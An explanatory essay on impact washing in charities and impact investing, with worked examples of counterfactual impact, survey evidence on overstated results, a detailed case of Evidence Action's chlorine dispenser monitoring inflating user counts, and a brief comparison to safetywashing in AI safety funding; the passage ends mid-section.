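# Impact Washing in Charity and Impact Investing, and What It Teaches About AI Safety Funding

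## What impact washing is and what an impact claim must show

Impact washing means presenting work as doing more social or environmental good than the evidence supports, in a way that attracts money or approval. Charities can do it when they ask for donations, investment funds when they court clients who want both profit and social benefit, and research groups when they apply for grants. The people who pay are seldom the people the work is meant to help, so they learn how it went mostly from the organisation that wants their money.

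An impact claim is a statement to a funder that an organisation's work caused or will cause some good. Funders receive these claims in different settings. GiveWell, an American nonprofit, studies charities, mostly in global health, and steers donors' money to the few with the strongest evidence. An impact fund pools investors' money and puts it into businesses that it expects to do good and repay the money. It receives impact claims from those businesses and makes its own to its investors. An AI safety grantmaker, such as Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), pays for research, training and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It often has to judge claims about disasters that have not happened, whereas a donor to a malaria charity can at least ask how many children fell ill.

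### Where the term comes from

The term "impact washing" comes from "greenwashing", which means marketing a product or company as better for the environment than it is. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay on hotel notices, according to Scientific American's *Corporations Should Mean What They Say on Sustainability*. The University of Chicago's *Here's How We Can Strengthen the Integrity of Impact Investing Against Greenwashing* traces the idea to a 1983 stay at a hotel that urged guests to reuse their towels. Reusing towels saves water, but it also saves the hotel money on laundry, and Westerveld suspected that saving money was the hotel's real reason.

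Impact investing is newer. Participants in a 2007 Rockefeller Foundation meeting in Italy coined the term (Harji and Jackson, 2012, *Accelerating Impact*). The industry's founding manifesto, the Monitor Institute's *Investing for Social & Environmental Impact* (2009), defined impact investing as actively placing capital in businesses and funds that generate social or environmental good and return at least the investor's original sum. The institute listed the danger that impact investing would be "too easy", with people defining impact so loosely that the practice became "feel good" rather than "do good". At worst, it warned, money would move out of philanthropy into investments that did little good.

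The institute also guessed that the market could reach about $500 billion within five to ten years. In 2019 the Global Impact Investing Network (GIIN), the industry's main association, put it at $502 billion, mostly from investors' own figures. Agreement on what counted as an impact investment had grown more slowly than the market. In a speech that year, GIIN's chief executive, Amit Bouri, warned that undeserved impact labels would dilute the brand and that the resulting scepticism would hurt the whole industry, according to IPE, a trade magazine for European pension funds. A delegate at the event asked whether impact washing might be "a necessary evil", and whether scaring off new investors was the bigger danger.

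Definitions of impact washing vary. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as billing a project as impactful to raise capital when it brings little or no tangible benefit. The Financial Inclusion Centre (2024), a British research group, also includes financial firms that seek credit for merely acceptable conduct or put a social label on ordinary profit-seeking finance. The evaluation unit of the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, defines impact washing as the tendency to claim results "not directly due to the investment". This definition is the most useful for checking a claim, because evidence can in principle show whether the investment caused the results.

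### From money to impact

Much impact washing presents one link in the chain from an organization's work to its effects as if it were another. Carleton University's *Measuring What Matters*, an article that draws on surveys of Canadian charities, illustrates these links with workshops, skills and unemployment. The example can be extended with a hypothetical job-training charity.

The inputs are the resources the charity uses, here a grant of $200,000, two teachers and a rented hall. The outputs are what the charity delivers, here 40 workshops and 100 people who finish the course. Outcomes are changes in the people the work is meant to affect. Here, the trainees write better applications, and six months later 70 of the 100 have jobs. Impact, as Carleton uses the word, means a broader and longer-term change, such as a lower unemployment rate. Evaluators also use "impact" more narrowly to mean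 the part of an outcome that the programme caused, and an impact claim must show impact in this narrower sense.

The charity could mislead its donors even if every number it gave them were correct. "We helped 100 people towards employment" gives an output where the reader expects an outcome. "Our course put 70 people into work" implies that the course caused the whole outcome. "We are bringing down unemployment in our town" makes a broader claim, about the whole town. If local employers had a fixed number of vacancies, the trainees may simply have taken jobs that other townspeople would have got, leaving the unemployment rate unchanged.

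The confusion is common. In the surveys that Carleton describes, 81% of charities said they measured impact in some form, but only 8% ran evaluations that compared results with what would have happened otherwise. One respondent knew of no way to measure impact beyond counting participants and collecting some of their comments. Similarly, Harji and Jackson noted that the standard set of measures the young impact investing industry built for itself covered outputs, but not outcomes or impacts.

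The 8% figure alone is not a reason to fault these charities. Most of them evaluate in order to learn and improve, and few have the money and skills for a proper comparison. The problem arises when a fundraising letter presents a number that staff collected to improve a course as proof that the course works.

### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme, grant or investment. Suppose 45 of the 70 trainees who found work would have found it anyway, because they would have kept looking and some employers were hiring. The course's impact is then 70 − 45 = 25 jobs.

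The $200,000 grant comes to about $2,860 for each trainee in work, but $8,000 for each job the course caused. Counting only the jobs a course caused can also change which charity a donor should choose. Another course with the same budget might take people who have been out of work for years. If 50 of its 100 trainees find jobs, and 10 would have done so without the course, it caused 40 jobs at $5,000 each. A donor who compared placement rates would have picked the first course, even though it caused fewer jobs for the same money.

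Nobody can observe the 45 directly, since all 100 trainees took the course. An evaluator has to estimate it, usually by following similar people who did not take it. The estimate is also subject to chance. With 100 trainees and 100 people in the comparison group, the 95% margin around the estimate of 25 is about 13 either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 38 jobs. With 20 people in each group, if 14 trainees and 9 people in the comparison group are in work, the estimate is still 25 per hundred, but the range runs from about −5 to 55. A charity that small could be honest and still be unable to show that its course had any effect.

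The comparison also has to be with the right people. Suppose the charity looks up a random group of 100 unemployed people in the same town and finds that 30 got jobs over the same six months. The gap of 40 looks like a generous effect. But the people who signed up for the course were keener, or better qualified, than the average job-seeker, and 45 of them would have found work without it. The gap splits into two parts:

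70 − 30 = (70 − 45) + (45 − 30) = 25 + 15

The 25 is the effect of the course, and the 15 is a selection effect, a difference in results that comes from who took part rather than from what the programme did for them. Selection effects grow when the organisation chooses the participants. If the charity interviews applicants next year and admits the most promising, perhaps 85 will find work, of whom 75 would have found it without the course. The placement rate would rise from 70% to 85%, while the number of jobs the course caused would fall from 25 to 10. This can happen in any programme that selects excellent people, so it matters a great deal for fellowships.

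If the trainer is a business and an impact fund lends it money, the fund can't automatically claim the 25 extra jobs, because the course might have run without the loan. Investors use the word additionality for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without their money. If a bank would have lent on the same terms, the fund's additionality is zero, however good the teaching. If the business would otherwise have trained only 60 people instead of 100, the loan paid for 40 more places, and at 25 extra jobs per hundred trainees the fund can claim 10. The same arithmetic applies to grantmakers. If three funders each report all 25 jobs, they report 75 in total, though the course produced only 25.

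### Lying and hoping

Writers disagree about whether impact washing requires an intent to mislead. O'Flynn and Higdon (2019), in *Is participatory impact investing the antidote to "impact washing"?*, reserve the term for companies and funds that make their claims "in bad faith". In the speech that IPE reported, Bouri said that some people would misuse the label on purpose to profit from it, while others "simply may not know any better". A definition that covers both is more practical for a funder, because the money is wasted either way and intent is hard to see from outside.

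Whether an overstatement is deliberate or unwitting matters when someone has to fix it. In deliberate exaggeration, somebody knows the claim is false, as when a charity invents graduates or reports jobs that it knows fell through. Unwitting overstatement can have several causes. Hopeful staff may hear a graduate say that an interview went well and record a job. The charity may rely on a convenience sample. If 50 of the 70 employed trainees answer the follow-up call, but only 10 of the 30 unemployed ones do, the charity finds 50 of 60 in work and reports 83% when the true rate is 70%. Or nobody may write up the failures, as when a charity runs courses in five towns and describes only the two that went best.

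An auditor who checks names against payslips will catch the invented graduates, and the threat of such a check, backed by penalties, may deter other charities. The same auditor would accept the misleading 83% figure, because all 50 people really do have jobs. To avoid that error, staff who did not teach the course should make the calls, try repeatedly to reach everyone on the list, agree beforehand on what counts as a job, and publish results for all five towns. These steps would do little to stop a determined liar who controls the list.

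Surveys of impact investors suggest that much of the overstatement is unwitting. Of the 264 investors who answered a question about the industry's problems for GIIN's *State of the Market 2025*, about 71% saw impact washing as a problem for the industry, but only 10% saw it in their own organisation. When asked to compare their impact with that of their peers, 35% rated theirs better, 42% rated it about the same and 23% were unsure. None rated it worse, a result GIIN calls statistically improbable. Investors who were content with their impact more often cited a feeling of contributing to positive change (86%) than satisfactory impact performance (61%).

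The same pattern appeared five years earlier in GIIN's *Annual Impact Investor Survey 2020* (Hand, Dithrich and colleagues, 2020). In that survey, 99% of investors said they had met their expectations for impact since they began, while 66% expected impact washing to be a challenge for the market and 39% did not have their impact independently verified.

Self-selection can hardly explain why none of nearly 300 investors rated themselves below average, though it may have raised the ratings. GIIN sent its 2025 survey to nearly 26,000 organisations and got usable answers from 374 active impact investors, who may well be better than the rest. Some may also have knowingly overrated themselves to their own trade association. But honest investors who judge their own work with no outside measure would produce the same result, and impact washing would be widespread in a field of such investors even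 if almost none of them lied.

### Safetywashing

AI safety has its own version of the word, "safetywashing", which has two meanings. In the older and looser sense, it is like greenwashing. An AI company advertises a concern for safety that its conduct does not support. It might create a safety team and feature it in interviews but give it no say over what the company releases. People who worked on AI ethics recall hearing the word used this way around 2018, and it spread a few years later among researchers concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. People who use the word also disagree about whether it implies intent.

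*Safetywashing* (2024) gives the word a more technical meaning, which bears more directly on funding. It applies the word to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark is safetywashing if its makers present it as a measure of safety when its scores mainly track general capability, meaning how able a model is across all kinds of tasks. By the paper's analysis, about half of safety benchmarks had this problem, often without their makers intending it. The same charge can apply to a project that wins a safety grant for work that mainly makes models more capable.

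Suppose a team receives a grant to make models more truthful, and the score on its chosen test rises from 60 to 80 over a year. If that test mostly tracks capability, larger models would have raised the score without any safety research, perhaps to 78, and the grant would account for only two of the 20 points. The models may really be more truthful, just as the 70 trainees really have jobs, but a grantmaker who credits the project with all 20 points makes the same mistake as a donor who credits the job-training course with all 70 jobs.

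## Why overstated results attract donors and investors

A person who buys bad shoes soon finds out and can return them, but a donor who buys shoes for a stranger may never find out. Suppose the job-training charity writes to its donors that 85 of its 100 trainees found work, when only 70 had. The trainees don't see the letter, each knows only their own outcome, and the donors don't know any of them. Dang and Owens (2019) argue in *Does transparency come at the cost of charitable services?* that this distance between funders and beneficiaries gives charities ample opportunity and incentive to mislead.

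Impact investing has the same gap. Ethnographers who studied it for IMPACT HAU, a project funded by the European Research Council, found the intended beneficiaries "largely absent from the discussion", according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The gap is even wider in AI safety. If no disaster happens, the people a grant was meant to protect can't tell whether it helped, so they have no reason to complain if it achieved nothing.

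### When it pays to overstate

Leaving conscience aside, overstating pays when

G > p × L

G is the extra funding from the overstatement, p is the chance that someone catches it, and L is what the charity then loses, including future donations and any money it has to return.

Suppose an honest letter would raise $200,000 and the letter claiming 85 jobs raises $230,000, so that G is $30,000. If the truth came out, the charity would lose $300,000 in donations over the next few years. If p, the chance of that happening, is 2%, the expected loss is $6,000, and the charity gains $24,000 on average by overstating. The break-even chance is 10%. A funder who properly checked one grant in five, at random, would raise the expected loss to $60,000, and overstating would lose the charity money on average. The funder could instead leave p at 2% and threaten a bigger penalty, but the penalty would have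 to reach $1.5 million to cancel the gain, and a charity of this size doesn't have that much to lose. For small organisations, better checking is the more realistic deterrent.

Inflated results can spread even if no charity calculates what it would gain from them. Suppose two charities are equally good, but one phones only the graduates who are easy to reach and reports 83% in work, while the other tracks everyone down and reports 70%. Donors who compare the two give to the first. It grows, and other charities copy its methods. After some years, most of the field could be reporting inflated numbers.

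Dang and Owens build a fuller model, in which the charity also decides how much to exaggerate. In a simplified form, the donor pays w for each unit of reported result. Each unit of exaggeration costs the charity c in expected damage to its reputation, and making the books look right costs gb²/2 for an exaggeration of size b, so it gets harder the further the charity goes. The charity's net gain is wb − cb − gb²/2, which is largest at

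b = (w − c) / g

With a grant of £10 per person helped, c at £4 and g at 0.02, the charity does best by inventing 300 people. If c rises to £8 it invents 100, and at £10 or more it invents none. Donors in the model expect some exaggeration and mark every report down accordingly, so a charity that reports truthfully gets less than it deserves.

Dang and Owens also looked for signs of misreporting in the accounts of 10,322 British charities. They used Benford's law, which predicts that about 30% of naturally occurring numbers begin with a 1 and under 5% with a 9. People who make numbers up rarely reproduce this pattern. For about a quarter of the charities, the accounts departed from it by more than a standard statistical test allows. Departures were smaller among charities that paid for audits or received government grants, as one would expect if a higher chance of detection deters misreporting.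 The quarter is only a rough estimate of misreporting, since careless bookkeeping can produce the same departures and about one honest charity in twenty would fail such a test by chance. The test also covers only financial accounts. Auditing them makes a false expense more likely to be caught, but not a false claim that the course put 85 people into work.

### Managers who inflate for the cause

The calculation above treats the charity as a single actor, but a manager writes the letter, and the penalty may fall on the manager or on the charity. In *Understanding and Deterring Misreporting in Nonprofits*, Chan and Zhang (2021) used an experiment on an online labour market to test whether the difference matters. Participants chose between managing a nonprofit, which raised money for a real charity of their choice, and another job that raised none. The nonprofit job paid less than the alternative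 for a random group and more for the others.

Each manager then privately learned their nonprofit's programme ratio, which in this game was the share of donated money that would reach the charity. Rating agencies judge real charities by the ratio of mission spending to total spending. Managers could report the true ratio or inflate it. Other participants, playing donors, could choose a nonprofit by its reported ratio or audit, which sent their money to the nonprofit with the higher true ratio.

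Without penalties, managers misreported about equally often at both pay levels, but for different reasons. The low-paid job drew people who cared about their charity, while the better-paid job drew mostly people who wanted the money, with only about a third committed to the mission. Texas McCombs' *Why Do Nonprofits Misreport Their Financial Performance?*, an article from Chan's business school, reports that 14% of the committed managers in the better-paid job inflated the ratio, compared with 33% of equally committed managers in the low-paid job. Chan's explanation is that giving up pay for a cause gives people a "moral license" to bend the truth for it. Since the overall rates were similar, the managers who came for the money must have inflated the ratio more often than their committed colleagues.

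A penalty on the nonprofit worked better where pay was low, and a penalty on the manager worked better where pay was high. This fits the condition above and adds that a loss deters only people who care about it. A researcher who has turned down an AI company's salary to work at a safety nonprofit is in roughly the same position as the low-paid managers. An online game is weak evidence about such a researcher, but it counts against the idea that people who have made sacrifices for a cause don't need to be checked.

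*Cheating for the Cause* (Hobson, Sommerfeldt and Wang, 2018) found that performance-based pay made people less likely to misreport for the sake of a social mission. This held even among people attending a real charity's conference, where a false report brought the charity more donations. Perhaps a lie is harder to excuse as generosity when it also raises one's own pay. Evidence from charities' actual accounts points the other way, however. Some charities report spending nothing on fundraising, which is hard to believe, and *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* links such misreporting to stronger incentives for managers. Both results could be true if performance-based pay discourages people from lying for the cause but encourages them to lie for their own gain.

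An audit in the Texas game always revealed a nonprofit's true ratio, because that ratio was on file. But no record shows how many jobs a training course caused, so a donor who wants to check that claim has to pay for a study.

### Investors pay for some impact, but hardly more for more

How much money an overstatement brings in depends on how funders respond to the size of a claim. *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022) measured this response in 196 experienced private investors recruited through a Dutch investors' association. Each investor chose between two funds with identical past returns and risk, one of which also cut carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers achieved these cuts by paying for verified projects. Over several rounds, they raised the fee on whichever fund the investor preferred, to find the most the investor would pay for the greener one.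 To make the choices count, they invested €1,000 for each of ten investors drawn at random.

Half of the investors saw a fund that saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the other half saw one that saved five tonnes. The first group would pay an extra €42.49 on average and the second €48.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investors had been paying attention, as 95% could state the exact saving afterwards. They could also respond to size when they cared about it. In a version that varied past returns instead, investors would pay €12.82 for an advantage of half a percentage point a year and €121.22 for one of five points. Experience didn't change the result, as 118 dedicated impact investors, typically millionaires, would pay €48.38 for half a tonne and €49.64 for five.

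A fund that exaggerated its impact tenfold would have earned only about €6 more per €1,000, while going from no impact to some was worth about €45. Funds therefore have a strong reason to show some impact and little reason to spend money on increasing it. Heeb and colleagues conclude that financial firms have an incentive to sell "warm glow", the good feeling of having done the right thing. The investors who felt better about choosing the green fund paid more for it, but five tonnes made them feel no better than half a tonne did.

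Investors responded a little more to impact when they could compare funds. Another 197 investors saw a conventional fund and two green ones side by side. In one group, the green funds saved half a tonne and five tonnes, and investors would pay an average of €31.09 and €40.07 extra for them. In the other group, the green funds saved a twentieth of a tonne and half a tonne, and investors would pay an average of €28.01 and €36.89 extra. Investors would therefore pay more for the half-tonne fund when it was the better of the two green funds, so a fund can gain simply by appearing next to weaker ones.

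The result may not hold everywhere. Heeb and colleagues discuss two other experiments in which investors did pay more for investments with greater benefits. Both expressed the benefit as money donated to charity, which an investor can compare directly with a fee. Funders may weigh the size of a claim properly when the benefit is stated in money, like the price. That would be hard to do in AI safety, where few people would know how much money a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe is worth.

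### Numbers for the brochure

Maoz Brown and Lauren Kaufmann, researchers at the Wharton School, wondered why almost no impact investor in GIIN's surveys reports falling short when the work is so difficult. They interviewed staff at 135 impact investing organisations, asking for one deal that had succeeded on impact and one that had disappointed, and described the results in Impact Entrepreneur's *Impact Underperformance*. Interviewees cited impact metrics for 82% of the successes but only 24% of the disappointments, which they mostly blamed on poor returns, weak sales or bad management. One interviewee said the purpose of impact data had been "to share success".

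People may remember the numbers from their successes better, but Brown told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, that the two researchers had pressed for impact data on the disappointing deals and usually got none. They also reviewed about 100 impact reports. Only about 14% of the public reports gave a numerical target, and all of those reported success. The researchers had picked the funds behind the reports because they seemed likely to measure impact better than most.

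Most investors in the funds are content with anecdotes and simple tallies, such as how many patients a company had served, according to Brown and Kaufmann's interviewees, as reported by the Wharton Social Impact Initiative. The exceptions were charitable foundations and development finance institutions, which governments set up to invest in poorer countries. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety, where much of the money comes from philanthropic grantmakers.

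Kaufmann later worked with Helet Botha of the University of Michigan-Dearborn on a study for the *Journal of Business Ethics*, using 124 interviews with impact investors and an experiment with 435 participants. Kaufmann and Botha report that few investors followed up on whether their strategy was having a positive effect. Many assumed that certain businesses, such as solar companies or microfinance lenders, were inherently good for society, and after that they monitored the finances. More than half thought that profit and impact were inseparable, according to the British business magazine Raconteur. Investors considered the risk of failing to do good mainly before they invested, and much less, or not at all, afterward. The two studies are not fully independent, since Kaufmann co-led both and both rely on what investors say about themselves, but both found that investors largely stop checking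 for impact once they have invested.

Fund managers' pay gives them little reason to keep checking impact, because it depends more on financial returns. *Operationalizing Impact* (Brown, Klein and Wry, 2025) surveyed 222 impact funds, a quarter of those approached, and asked managers to rate statements about their fund from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, managers gave 4.5 to the statement that their marketing materials emphasised impact and 4.0 to the equivalent statement about financial returns. They gave 4.2 to the statement that carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that its managers keep, depended on financial returns, but only 2.8 to the statement that it depended on impact. The gap was smaller for bonuses and promotions, at 3.7 for financial returns and 3.4 for impact.

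*Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, describes growing demand for deals that tie part of the managers' share to sustainability outcomes. Such deals give managers a reason both to care about the impact figure and to inflate it.

### The charitable reading

Brown, Klein and Wry offer two explanations for their results. Some funds may be impact washing, and others may hold back from tying pay to impact because they can't measure it well. They suspect a mixture. Wry said in a Knowledge at Wharton article on the survey that he thinks deliberate impact washing "isn't very common". Krlev, Kaufmann and Brown (2025) also stress that impact is hard to measure, which leaves managers unsure how to measure it and whether their work has any effect.

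Clean cookstoves, an example from Brown and Kaufmann, show how hard it is to measure impact. A phone survey can tell a fund how many buyers are poor and how many say their lives have improved. Finding out whether the stoves improve anyone's health takes a research project, which few funds have the money, staff or training to do. Brown and Kaufmann think it often makes more sense for a fund to read the existing research before it invests. A fund that does this in good faith and then counts stoves sold hasn't deceived anyone, as long as it reports the number of stoves and doesn't claim to have measured better health. Even a fund that misses its goals may have behaved well. AUT's *Time to introduce impact-risk statements* says that "not every shortfall indicates misconduct".

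But good faith doesn't change the calculation. If a fund can't measure its own impact, an outsider will struggle to catch it overstating, so p is close to zero for honest and dishonest funds alike. Wry worries that weak measurement lets cynical investors and entrepreneurs claim the impact label when they only want the returns.

Weak measurement can also be the safer choice for an honest manager. Suppose a careful evaluation has a 60% chance of a good result, which would bring the manager's next fund an extra $1 million in fees, and a 40% chance of a shortfall, which would cost it $5 million. On average, the manager loses 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = $1.4 million by evaluating, not counting the price of the evaluation. Kaufmann told Raconteur that investors hesitate to admit misses for fear of giving sceptics ammunition. Brown suggests that a fund's investors make clear they won't punish a shortfall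 if the manager explains it and is dealing with it. In this example, that promise would have to cut the cost of a shortfall to below $1.5 million to make the evaluation worthwhile. Brown and Kaufmann expect foundations that invest their own money to move first, because they have fewer outsiders to impress.

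## How charities' own data come to overstate results

Evidence Action, a nonprofit that runs low-cost health programmes in Africa and Asia, checks its results more closely than most charities do. Its Dispensers for Safe Water programme supplies chlorine to villages in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi that have no piped water. Every quarter, staff tested the drinking water in a sample of homes. In Uganda and Malawi they still recorded about three times as many users as the programme had.

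A chlorine dispenser is a tank beside a well, spring or borehole. People turn a valve to release a dose of chlorine into their jerrycan, then fill it with water, and the chlorine kills germs on the walk home. Village volunteers, known as promoters, refill the tank and encourage their neighbours to use it. But people have to turn the valve on every trip, some dislike the taste or smell, and the tank may be empty. The dispenser is an output, while the outcome is treated water in people's homes, which depends on what each family does.

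### A grant that met its targets

In January 2022 GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million for the programme, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded. Of this, $48.8 million was for running and expanding the programme, and $15.9 million was a reserve for winding it down gradually if GiveWell withdrew. According to GiveWell's explanation of the grant, *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, GiveWell thought the programme would do six to seven times as much good per dollar as giving poor people cash. It also expected the charity to supply high-quality monitoring data.

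By the end of 2023 the grant seemed to be on track. Evidence Action had installed about 24,000 new dispensers in Uganda and Malawi, as planned, and was running about 53,000 in all, slightly more than projected, at 92% of the projected cost. Its staff found chlorine in the water of 56% of households, against a forecast of 55%. The monitoring data implied 5.1 million users, compared with the 4.7 million GiveWell had expected. These figures come from GiveWell's *Lookback* (September 2025), a review of the grant.

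GiveWell had also recorded forecasts when it made the grant. Six of the seven about the monitoring data came true, including one that use in the new areas would be within 10% of use in the old ones. GiveWell took this as a sign that it had been slightly under-confident in the data's precision. But the same organisation measured use in the same way in both places, so the figures could have been similar even if both were too high.

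### How outsiders found the gap

The first warning came from the Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago, which was following up an older trial in Kenya to learn whether treated water reduces child deaths. Its study area overlapped with Evidence Action's, and in March 2024 the researchers and the charity shared a comparison. Under plausible assumptions, only a third as many people in the overlapping villages were drinking chlorinated water as Evidence Action had recorded. The comparison was inconclusive because the data were several years old and the researchers had collected much of them during the pandemic with different methods.

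Evidence Action then ran its own check in 69 Kenyan villages. Its staff did their usual monitoring while independent surveyors tried to visit every household. Evidence Action concluded that about 566,000 Kenyans were using the dispensers, not 898,000. Its records had in fact understated how many people had access to a dispenser, by 11%, but they put use among those people at 44% when it was closer to 24%. The two errors partly cancel:

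1.11 × (24 / 44) ≈ 0.61

Kenya had about 40% fewer users than recorded, according to both organisations' written accounts. A GiveWell officer later put the gap at 60% in a podcast.

Nobody yet knew whether Uganda and Malawi had the same problem. GiveWell had cut its estimate of users by 10% in 2022 as a precaution, and in 2025 it provisionally assumed that those two countries had 25% fewer users than previously estimated. In the meantime it paid about $926,000, equal to about 1.4% of the 2022 grant, for an outside survey described in its *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action*. The Development Innovation Lab in Chicago designed the survey, and Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, planned to visit about 5,100 households in 160 villages.

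The surveyors took a census of households to get the best available estimate of use. In the same villages, they also had outside staff repeat Evidence Action's routine monitoring. They did this to learn whether a gap between the charity's figures and the census came from the monitoring method or from how the charity's staff carried it out.

In 2026, Evidence Action reported in *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* that there were about 70% fewer users than recorded. In Dang and Owens's model, donors protect themselves by discounting every report. GiveWell did this twice, but both discounts were far too small.

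### How many people, exactly

The table shows the recorded figures for 2023. The first two rows and the rates of use come from GiveWell's spreadsheet and its review of the grant, and the other figures were calculated by multiplication.

| | Malawi | Uganda | Kenya | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensers | 15,900 | 17,900 | 18,900 | 52,800 |
| People per dispenser | 165 | 247 | 105 | |
| People with access | 2.6m | 4.4m | 2.0m | 9.0m |
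| Share with chlorine in their water | 60% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| Recorded users | 1.6m | 2.5m | 1.0m | 5.1m |

In Uganda and Malawi together, the records showed 58 users for every 100 people with access. Evidence Action found that it had overestimated access and that the rate of use among people with access was roughly a third of the recorded rate. If only 90 of every 100 people really had access, and about 19% of them (a third of 58%) were users, there were 17 users instead of 58, or "70% fewer". The error in access may have been larger, because Evidence Action now counts 5.2 million people with access in the two countries and the table lists 7.0 million. If so, the rate of use was nearer 40% of the recorded rate, and the total number of users is the same.

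GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* puts the programme's users in Uganda and Malawi at "roughly 2 million rather than 5 million". Most likely, both figures also include Kenya and Evidence Action's 70% doesn't. The 2023 data give 4.1 million users for Uganda and Malawi, and with the same number of dispensers, recorded use would have had to rise from 58% to 71% to reach 5 million. The 5 million does fit all three countries. So does the 2 million, since 30% of 4.1 million is 1.2 million, and Kenya's 566,000 brings the total to about 1.8 million.

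In March 2023, Bah (2023) told supporters in *A note from our CEO, Kanika Bah* that the charity's goal was "reaching 9 million people" in the three countries by the end of the year. The table shows 9.0 million people with access, so the charity met that goal by its own records. But perhaps one in five of those people was using a dispenser, and a reader could easily have taken "reaching" to mean that all of them were.

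The programme's impact fell by a larger proportion than its number of users, because some people would have treated their water anyway. GiveWell estimates that about 9% of people in the Malawian programme areas would do so without dispensers. On the recorded figures, the programme raised the share from 9% to 60%, a gain of 51 percentage points. If true use was a third of the recorded level, or 20%, the gain was 11 points, just over a fifth of what GiveWell thought it was paying for.

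### Where the bias came in

Evidence Action's *DSW 2023 Routine Monitoring Report* (2024) describes the monitoring method, and GiveWell's podcast and the charity's 2026 account explain what went wrong with it. Each quarter, the monitoring team drew a random sample of water points from its database of active dispensers, and this step seems to have worked.

A surveyor employed by Evidence Action then arrived at the water point unannounced and asked a promoter to list every household that used it. This was much cheaper than a census, and promoters know the village's water habits well. But their job is to get people to use chlorine, and they may think first of the neighbours who do. Evidence Action found that the lists tended to leave out households that had stopped treating their water or had never started.

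The surveyor used a paper table of random numbers to pick four households from the list. Surveyors had daily quotas, and if nobody was home, trying next door was easier than drawing another number. Afterwards, no one could tell which households had been drawn. GiveWell admits it is hard to prove that surveyors swapped households, but a strong hint is that 66% of households said they used the dispenser in the charity's monitoring, while only about 30% told outside surveyors so. Some people may also have told the programme's own staff what they thought the staff wanted to hear.

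At each house the surveyor asked for a glass of drinking water and added a chemical that turns pink if chlorine is present. The surveyor then matched the sample to a shade on a colour wheel to read the concentration. The faintest shade means 0.2 milligrams per litre, and below that the water looks clear. Even among the outside surveyors' positive readings, about 40% were at exactly 0.2, so a large part of the result depends on whether someone sees a slight tint. The sky or a row of trees behind the sample can change the reading, and a GiveWell officer visiting India noticed that a red shirt can too.

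Someone who hopes the programme is working will tend to see pink when reading a colour-wheel chlorine test. When Evidence Action began to require a photograph of each test, recorded chlorination fell by 20 percentage points. The water itself had presumably not changed much, so this drop is the best evidence about this step. Digital meters avoid the problem, but colour wheels cost about 80% less.

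As quality checks, the charity's supervisors phoned 5–10% of the surveyed households, and the team reviewed locations, timestamps and odd patterns of answers. These checks could catch invented visits but not households missing from the list, because supervisors only phoned homes that a surveyor had already visited. The calls also couldn't confirm how pink a glass of water had been the week before.

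None of these errors would have been a disaster alone, but they multiply. Three errors that each inflate a figure by 45% will triple it, because 1.45 × 1.45 × 1.45 is about 3. In this case the choice of households may account for a factor of 66/30, or 2.2, and generous reading of the wheel would then need to contribute only a further factor of 1.4. On its podcast in February 2026, GiveWell described five or six contributing problems. By June, in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), staff described three or four biases that multiply.

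They had also become fairly convinced that most of the gap came from staff not following the written protocol. GiveWell had read the protocol before making the grant and suggested changes, which Evidence Action adopted. Even by reviewing documents carefully, a funder learns only what staff are supposed to do, not whether they do it when it is late and nobody is home.

Evidence Action puts more of the blame on a lack of independence. In its January 2024 report to GiveWell, it described the surveys as "independent of program operations", since a separate monitoring team ran them. Two years later it wrote that the field staff worked alongside the programme's teams and that "everyone naturally wanted the program to succeed". These explanations are compatible. The shortcuts staff took all biased the result in the same direction, and no outsider was there to notice.

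GiveWell says there was no fraud. A survey can't show what people intended, but the explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied. The charity also ran its own check in Kenya and then asked for outsiders to look at the other two countries, which a charity with something to hide would be unlikely to do.

The dispenser count could also overstate results, because Evidence Action counted a dispenser as maintained if it was present with all its parts, even if its tank was empty. In the outside survey, about 30% of the dispensers had no chlorine. Empty tanks don't fully explain which families used chlorine, since some didn't use full dispensers and others got chlorine elsewhere.

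### What happened next

With the same spending and 70% fewer users, each user costs 3.3 times as much. GiveWell estimated that renewing the grant for Uganda and Malawi would do about twice as much good as cash transfers, below its threshold of eight times, and declined to renew it. It had already let its funding for Kenya lapse, mainly because it had raised its threshold.

Evidence Action instead asks whether a programme can prevent the loss of a year of healthy life for $690 or less. The figure for Malawi was $1,061, so the charity is closing all of its roughly 16,200 dispensers there over 24 months. In Uganda it is keeping the 55% of dispensers where the figure is $618. It had already decided to withdraw from 56% of its Kenyan network. Hundreds of thousands of people who use the dispensers will lose them unless governments or villages take them over.

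GiveWell still defends the 2022 decision based on what it knew then, but thinks it should have paid for an outside survey sooner. Elie Hassenfeld, its chief executive, called it obvious that $900,000 is worth spending to check $65 million. He said GiveWell hadn't done so earlier mainly because it had few examples from other funders to learn from and too few staff to design such a survey. Erin Crossett, who leads its water team, added that GiveWell hadn't appreciated how hard it is to monitor water quality. All of GiveWell's recent water grants include an outside survey, and its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* describes outside checks on grantees' data as a standard part of its process.

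Evidence Action has digitised how it selects households and kept the photographs. It is also reviewing the monitoring of its other programmes, which it believes are safer because most use outside contractors or government records. But a device that adds chlorine inside piped water systems in Uganda and Malawi is monitored with the old method, and it already looks less widely used than the charity had thought.

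### When developers test their own products

One programme, however well documented, can't show how common this is. Education offers a broader test because many companies and researchers have measured how much teaching programmes raise test scores. Rebecca Wolf and three colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared studies by the programmes' makers with studies by independent researchers. They presented the work in 2019 and published it in 2020. The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit education newsroom, described the early version.

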